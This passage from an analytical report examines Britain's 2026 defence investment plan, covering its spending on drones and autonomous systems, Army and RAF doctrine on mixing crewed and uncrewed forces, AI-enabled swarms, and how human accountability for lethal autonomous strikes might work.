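The ministry had promised the investment plan for autumn 2025 but published it on 30 June 2026. AsiaOne's *Britain sets out a plan for future defence* (2026) described repeated delays as military leaders and the Treasury argued over cost. Knighton conceded to MPs in January that the budget could not cover both the existing programme and everything in the SDR. He refused to confirm reports of a £28 billion shortfall. The Defence Secretary, John Healey, resigned over funding in June, and his successor, Dan Jarvis, published the plan less than three weeks later.

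It provides £298 billion for defence over four years, £15 billion more than the previous settlement. Just over £5 billion of that, less than 2 per cent, is for drones and other autonomous systems. The government calls this its largest ever investment in drones, but little of it is for the kind that Knighton saw in use over Pokrovsk.

| What the money is for | Amount over four years |
|---|---|
| Uncrewed ships and submarines, and a new class of crewed ship to control them | at least £1.3bn |
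| Autonomous minehunting | £1.1bn |
| Cheap expendable systems and weapons for the Army, commandos and special forces | £400m |
| Long-range surveillance for the Army, including up to 24 drones | £310m |
| Uncrewed Systems Centre, including a test site in Swindon | £310m |
| Autonomous jets to fly with crewed fighters | £300m |
| Drones for aircraft carriers | almost £250m |
| Protection of seabed cables and pipelines | £230m |
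| Up to 24 armed drones to fly with Apache helicopters | £220m |
| Low-cost, long-range attack drones | at least £210m |
| Uncrewed ground vehicles | £150m |
| Swarms of small drones and other payloads launched from aircraft | £50m |

Naval projects get about 60 per cent of the money in the table, while the Army's cheap expendable systems and the long-range attack drones together get about an eighth. This may well be the right balance for an island that has to track submarines and guard cables, but it won't do much to prepare the Army for a kill zone.

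The £400 million for cheap systems includes an extra £50 million over 12 months for the Army's RAPSTONE programme, which will buy FPV and interceptor drones. At Ukraine's 2025 price of about $600 each, £50 million would buy roughly 110,000 FPVs, enough for a little over two weeks at Ukraine's current rate of drone use. Britain would probably get fewer, because some of the money will go to interceptors and British firms are unlikely to match Ukrainian prices. The purchase would be a tiny reserve for a long war, and is more useful for training pilots and keeping a few manufacturers in practice.

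Much of the money also arrives late. The plan's two budget lines for AI, autonomy and uncrewed systems together rise from £710 million in 2026–27 to £1.46 billion in 2029–30. Knighton told peers that NATO expects the risk from Russia to peak around 2030, so much of the equipment may reach the forces after the most dangerous years have begun. The autonomous fighter is due to fly as a demonstrator by 2030 but has no date for entering service.

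The ministry has left some money unallocated for the years after 2030 because it expects to buy technology that nobody has invented yet. This is one of the plan's best ideas. But another new rule limits this flexibility by allowing work on a new capability to start only once the ministry's top official judges it affordable and deliverable. The rule should prevent the overcommitment that Knighton described to MPs. But if the official applies it as strictly to small drone projects as to warships, it will add another approval to a process that Knighton thinks already has too many.

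To make room, the government dropped its plans for the Type 83 destroyer and the Type 32 frigate in favour of a mix of crewed and uncrewed ships. In *Professor Peter Lee writes for the Conversation*, Lee called the loss of the destroyer the plan's most attention-grabbing news. The government also abandoned its own design for an amphibious assault ship and hopes to join a Dutch project instead. Jennings (2026) found in *UK DIP 2026* that delays and early retirements offset some of the gains in aviation.

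Most of the naval savings come from ships that Britain had not yet built, which fits Knighton's remark to peers two weeks earlier that cancelling something the forces have already bought doesn't get the money back. The cuts therefore do little harm to the fleet of 2026. The danger comes in the 2030s, when the navy will need uncrewed missile and radar ships to replace its current destroyers. It hopes to have a prototype missile ship by 2030.

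Knighton was more worried about day-to-day funding, which pays for training, exercises and operations. He told peers that its share of defence spending had fallen over 20 years from about 80 per cent to about 60 per cent, with the rest going on equipment and buildings. On the projections at the time, it would fall to half of defence spending by the early 2030s. Aviation fuel cost 88 per cent more than a year before. He said that without more day-to-day funding, the forces would have to "dial back" exercises and operations.

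The plan published two weeks later eased this only a little, if at all. Day-to-day funding rises by 7 per cent in cash between 2026–27 and 2029–30, which inflation could easily cancel out, while capital spending rises by 30 per cent. The forces will have more new equipment but perhaps no more money to practise with it. Exercises also let soldiers discover that a drone's battery dies in the cold or that its controls don't work with gloves on, and report this to the maker. If the ministry cuts exercises to save money, it will lose some of the quick feedback that Knighton admired in Ukraine.

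## Cheap drones, crewed platforms and human control

Most of the drone projects in the investment plan follow what Knighton calls the high-low mix. In his December 2025 lecture, he defined it as high-end platforms with cheaper autonomous systems added to them. These systems should make the whole force deadlier and more likely to survive, and Britain should be able to build them in large numbers and change them easily. He expects them to help jets, ships and tanks, which will stay in service.

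### Drones that help jets survive

Knighton first made this argument about aircraft. In his RAF lecture of November 2024, he said that until well into the 2030s the air force would have to fight with roughly the aircraft it already had. A new crewed fighter should then arrive from the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which Britain shares with Japan and Italy. But he thought even F-35s and GCAP fighters would need autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs), the RAF's term for uncrewed aircraft that support crewed combat aircraft. He called adding ACPs the most cost-effective way to get the numbers needed to win.

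The RAF's first ACP is StormShroud, an electronic warfare drone. It supports Typhoon and F-35B pilots by "blinding enemy radars", according to a caption in Breaking Defense's *Drones, fighters, armored vehicles* (2026).

A radar finds a jet by sending out a pulse and detecting the echo. The signal weakens in both directions, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the jet's distance. A jammer's noise travels only one way, so its strength falls with the square of the jammer's distance. A jammer 20 km from the radar therefore needs only a twenty-fifth of the power it would need at 100 km to mask the same echo, provided it lies in roughly the same direction as the jet. A small drone can't carry a powerful transmitter, but it can fly closer to the radar than anyone would want to send a pilot.

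Jamming doesn't protect the jet all the way to the target. When a jet halves its distance from the radar, its echo becomes 16 times stronger, and at some point the radar can pick it out of the noise. Jamming also reveals the drone's position, so the enemy may well shoot it down. The RAF then loses a drone and the enemy uses up a missile, which is a much better exchange for Britain than losing one of its few jets.

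It is less clear when StormShroud will be ready. In the 2024 lecture Knighton promised a usable ACP in service by the end of that financial year, and in July 2025 he thanked his team for delivering StormShroud in April. Yet in June 2026 the UK Government still planned to bring it into service "this year". Delivery and entry into service are different milestones, so both statements may be accurate, but then StormShroud was still not in service more than a year after delivery. Knighton also gave no price for it in either speech, and the investment plan's table of aircraft spending has no line for it, so outsiders can't check his claim of cost-effectiveness against the RAF's only ACP.

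The next ACP is a jet. In July 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard named it Storm Fighter and said it would be both a "guardian angel" and an "attack dog" for Typhoons and F-35s, according to Axios' *British robo-wingmen are "very much today's business"* (2026). The government wants such aircraft to carry extra missiles and sensors and fly far ahead of the crewed jets. A Storm Fighter could, for example, switch on its radar and pass what it finds to a Typhoon that keeps its own radar off to stay harder to find.

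The budget still goes overwhelmingly to crewed aircraft. The UK Government's investment plan gives these autonomous jets £300 million over four years, against £16.2 billion for GCAP, Typhoon and F-35 together. Less than 2 per cent of the total for the four programmes is a reasonable share for an aircraft that engineers have yet to design, but it won't add many aircraft this decade. TWZ's *UK sacrifices its future destroyer as part of massive bet on drones* notes that most of the autonomous systems in the whole plan don't appear to exist in physical form yet.

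Knighton's successor at the RAF, Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, expects a further shift towards uncrewed aircraft. He thinks the GCAP jet is "perhaps the last crewed fighter we will ever build", according to Forces News' *Airpower*, and that uncrewed fighters will start flying in British airspace in 2027. If he is right, the high-low mix is a step towards a mostly uncrewed air force. Knighton's definition doesn't rule that out, but his case for adding cheap systems to crewed ones would eventually stop applying.

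### The Army's 20-40-40 figures

In a speech at the *RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2025*, the head of the Army, General Sir Roly Walker (2025), divided the Army's equipment into three layers. He wanted 20 per cent of its lethality to come from "survivable" crewed platforms such as tanks and attack helicopters. Another 40 per cent would come from attritable systems, which are reusable but cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them, and 40 per cent from consumable ones such as one-way attack drones. Half the money would go to the crewed layer and half to the other two.

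Walker expects the crewed layer to supply 20 per cent of the lethality for half the money, and the cheaper layers to supply 80 per cent for the other half. He therefore expects a pound spent on the cheaper layers to yield four times as much lethality as a pound spent on the crewed layer.

This is a planning aim that nobody has measured, and it would be hard to measure because Walker's definition of lethality combines destroying the enemy, protecting one's own side and being able to keep doing both. He called the idea a hypothesis and hoped to test it with a prototype on a NATO exercise in 2027.

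The figures are also hard to reconcile. Walker said that crewed platforms now provide nearly all the Army's lethality, and that he wanted each to become five times more lethal without cutting their number to a fifth. If he meant a tank together with the drones around it, total lethality would rise fivefold and the tank itself would be as lethal as it is today. If he meant the tank alone, the total would have to rise 25-fold, because the improved tanks would supply only a fifth of it. The SDR's target is a tenfold increase. These figures are best read as round numbers that show the direction the Army wants to take.

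The fourfold return, even if correct, is an average. The hundredth drone around a tank probably adds less than the first, and the drones may depend on soldiers holding the ground they fly from. The average therefore doesn't justify moving money from tanks to drones until the Army has no tanks.

Walker's worked example is more persuasive. A pair of attack helicopters carries enough weapons to destroy 16 targets from 16 km away. Two more helicopters would raise this to 32 targets at the same range. For the same money, he said, the Army could give the original pair one-way attack drones and drones that carry weapons, and destroy more than 200 targets from over 50 km. The drones would add at least 184 targets, more than 11 times the 16 added by the extra helicopters.

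Those totals assume that every weapon works. If only 20 to 40 per cent of the drones got through, the range that Watling and Reynolds found for Ukrainian FPVs, they would still add about 37 to 74 kills, more than the helicopters would achieve even if all their missiles hit. But long-range drones may fare differently from FPVs, and the comparison covers only one mission. Helicopters that survive can rearm and fly again, while the Army has to replace every one-way drone it uses, so this half of the force depends on the factories discussed in the previous section.

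Spending has begun to shift. In the speech *Land Power and the Foundation of Deterrence*, Walker (2026) said that the Army had invested £300 million in attritable and consumable systems in six months and that soldiers now had 10,000 small drones. At Ukraine's rate of use, that many would last a day and a half. He wanted the move towards an even split of capital spending to be "unmistakable" by 2030.

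Over four years, the investment plan provides £5.5 billion for Ajax, Boxer, Challenger 3 and Apache, compared with £1.6 billion of new money for the Army's drones and ASGARD, the digital system that connects its sensors to its weapons. These figures overstate the imbalance, because the plan also counts missiles, rockets and shells as consumable and funds many of them separately.

Peter Lee objects that the plan doesn't say how many drones Britain will buy in total. He compares the 150,000 that Britain aims to make for Ukraine by the end of 2026 with the seven million or more that Ukraine expects to make for itself this year. A force that expects 80 per cent of its lethality from cheap systems should be able to say roughly how many it needs, even though Britain isn't fighting a war and doesn't need seven million.

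### Whether the tank still belongs in the middle

Keith Dear complained to MPs that the sceptics had retreated to calling drones mere helpers for large crewed machines, a description that fits Knighton's position fairly well. Walker gives the best reply, arguing that as long as armies have to seize and hold ground, soldiers will have to go there. Nobody would send them without body armour or a rifle, he argues, so their vehicles need armour and guns too. He accepts that crewed platforms alone would probably lose. A £20 million tank and its four experienced crew can fall to a £1,000 drone flown by someone with a few days' training.

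In *The tank is not dead*, the retired colonel Hamish de Bretton-Gordon gives an example from the Kharkiv region. A tank and a Bradley armoured vehicle from Ukraine's 475th Assault Regiment attacked a Russian position at Vilkhuvatka, supported by reconnaissance, FPV and bomber drones. One vehicle fired to keep the Russians down while the other moved. Russian drones attacked both vehicles repeatedly, but extra armour and screens protected them, and they came back undamaged.

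This shows that armour can still attack despite drones. It doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, because successful raids are more likely to be reported than failed ones, and de Bretton-Gordon acknowledges that Russia has lost thousands of tanks. Judging that would require the success rate of such attacks with and without supporting drones. Still, Knighton and Walker want British forces to be able to make exactly this sort of attack, and the drones were helping the tank rather than replacing it.

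### Swarms and the map of radio signals

At London Tech Week in June 2026, Knighton went further than he had in 2024. He said that current force structures "simply cannot generate sufficient scale or advantage" against enemies who use AI, and that Britain needed a "non-linear approach to building mass". By mass he means enough weapons and forces to keep fighting despite heavy losses. He proposed AI-enabled swarms, in which software coordinates many drones so that a few people can direct them.

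If every drone needs its own pilot, flying 100 drones at once takes 100 pilots. If software let one operator direct 20 drones, five operators could direct all 100, and 50 could direct 1,000. This would matter a lot to Britain, which has a small army. By mid-2025 it had trained just over 3,000 drone pilots and planned to train another 6,000 within a year.

Ukraine is a counterexample to Knighton's claim, since people still fly most of the huge number of drones it uses. A country can use drones at scale without swarms if it can find enough pilots and accept losing some of them. The claim is more plausible for a country that can't, though Knighton didn't estimate how large a force Britain needs or how many drones one person could control.

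Task Force RAID is also working on what Knighton calls a recognised electromagnetic environment picture, a shared map of who is transmitting, from where and on what frequency. Receivers spread across the battlefield can locate a transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches each one. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so if a signal reaches one receiver ten millionths of a second before another, the transmitter is 3 km closer to the first. A few such comparisons give the transmitter's position. Analysts then match the signal to known equipment, such as a drone controller or an air defence radar.

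With a good map, a drone unit could avoid frequencies the enemy was jamming, StormShroud's operators would know which radars were switched on, and gunners could find the enemy's drone pilots. British units would also be less likely to jam each other, as Russian forces often did in 2022. The map wouldn't show anything that doesn't transmit, including drones on fibre-optic cable.

Building it mostly means connecting receivers that belong to different services and use different formats. In this respect Knighton's programme comes closest to the RUSI article of November 2026 in which Noah Sylvia found that integrating systems and data had helped Ukraine more than AI had. Sylvia argues that an AI model needs large amounts of good data in training and in use, which a force can't supply until its systems share what they collect. Ukraine's units develop and buy much of their own technology, which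 makes them quick to adapt but often leaves their data scattered.

Sylvia's best example is Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian gun turret that can in theory engage drones by itself, though its crews rarely if ever use that mode. Technicians and users told him that the mode was immature and largely ineffective because they lacked good data to train the software, and that a person operating the turret remotely did better. Russia also keeps changing its long-range drones, so the training data goes out of date. AI does work in Ukraine for narrow tasks, such as following an object in a video or navigating without satellite signals.

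Sylvia based his finding on his own observations and conversations in Ukraine, so it is an informed judgement rather than a measured comparison. It also reflects what Ukraine could do with the data it had in 2026, and better-connected forces might get more from the same models.

Knighton would agree with much of it. In July 2025 he told air chiefs that even an exquisite air campaign would fail if it wasn't integrated with the other services, and he wants a "digitally connected" force. The budget also favours integration, with £1.8 billion for the Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the forces, and £100 million for Task Force RAID. Knighton and Sylvia differ mainly over timing. Knighton wants AI planning tools and swarms now, alongside the work on data, while Sylvia doubts that planning tools are worth prioritising where units lack the data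 and trained staff to use them. Sylvia's evidence suggests that the task force should finish its electromagnetic map before it expects much from its swarms.

### Accountability without approving every strike

At London Tech Week Knighton also set out the policy that humans remain accountable for decisions to use lethal force and that AI-enabled systems must have "context appropriate" human involvement, but he didn't promise that a person would approve every strike.

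A commander could send drones to attack artillery with different degrees of human control. An operator could approve each target, or the drones could choose targets while a supervisor watches and can stop them. The commander could also set an area, a time limit and a type of target, and leave the rest to the software. The commander could be accountable in all three cases, but a person approves each strike only in the first. The word "context" is compatible with all three. Knighton spoke of human involvement in the "development" of these systems. Taken literally, that could mean only the engineers' work before a drone leaves the factory. The wording may just be loose, since he also promised clear human accountability for any decision about applying lethal force.

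Walker said in 2026 that an Army corps headquarters using AI agents could plan in one hour instead of 72 and attack ten times the 24 targets a day it managed before. He said that in such headquarters "humans increasingly get to say yes or no".

Twenty-four targets a day is one an hour, and 240 is one every six minutes. If three people were on duty at all times, each could spend 18 minutes on a target. Human approval of every strike is therefore still possible at this level if the headquarters assigns enough people to it. The greater danger is that someone who has approved 200 good suggestions in a row may not examine the next one closely. Walker joked that he didn't know what the corps would do with the other 71 hours, and it could use a few of them to check targets.

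A swarm leaves much less time. If 100 drones reach their targets over two minutes and five operators share them, each operator has six seconds per target. The approval also has to reach the drone by radio, and jamming may stop it. An operator can approve an attack on a parked gun before the link fails, but not on a lorry that drives into view afterwards. The drone must then either give up the attack or attack without approval. The policy will have to settle this case, because always giving up loses much of the advantage of autonomy, and the alternative is to allow attacks on targets that no human has reviewed.

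If drones choose their own targets, accountability has to rest on what the commander knew before launch, including how often the software mistakes a tractor for a gun, which only testing can show. Knighton said that lethal decisions must be "assured", but he has yet to say how that fits with his call for less testing.

British forces could adopt Ukraine's practice of having an independent assessor check video after an attack, and use it to find mistakes as well as confirm kills. They could do this without the points and the shop, since Knighton disliked the rewards.

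Outsiders will struggle to judge any of this. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) says that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control.

The Ministry of Defence's written policy on AI is older than most of the technology. The ministry published its five ethical principles for AI in 2022, and they still underpinned *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), its report on how well the department was putting responsible AI into practice. Its main rulebook for adopting AI safely, JSP 936, dates from 2024. Officials discussed an update with an advisory panel in December 2025, according to the ministry's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025).

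In June 2026 Knighton said that a refreshed strategic approach to AI would appear later in the year, and the investment plan promised new policies on dependable AI and its responsible use. The ministry does not seem to have published the new approach by early December. Wes Streeting replaced Dan Jarvis, the Defence Secretary who signed the plan, over the summer, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). Until the new documents appear, the 2022 principles and the 2024 rulebook remain the policy, and Task Force RAID is developing swarms under them.

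### Artificial general intelligence and the atomic bomb

Knighton thinks much larger changes may be coming. In his August 2026 essay he wrote that artificial general intelligence "could mark as significant a discontinuity in progress as the atomic bomb", as Parker reported. He was comparing how abruptly the two might change the world, not how destructive they would be.

At London Tech Week he had admitted that he was "perhaps swayed by the AI doomsters" and secretly hoped, slightly, that progress would run into limits. He argued that existing models could transform warfare even if it did. He also said that the West had to control access to its most capable models. This resembles government efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but the comparison is weaker here because a thief can copy a model's files, while a country that steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium.

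If machines matched human judgement, that would weaken much of the case for crewed aircraft, and it would also be tempting to let drones choose their own targets. Knighton wants the armed forces to update their assumptions about AI every six months. That would mean about 17 updates before the GCAP fighter enters service, which its makers hope will happen by 2035. At each update, the forces should ask whether the fighter still needs a pilot.
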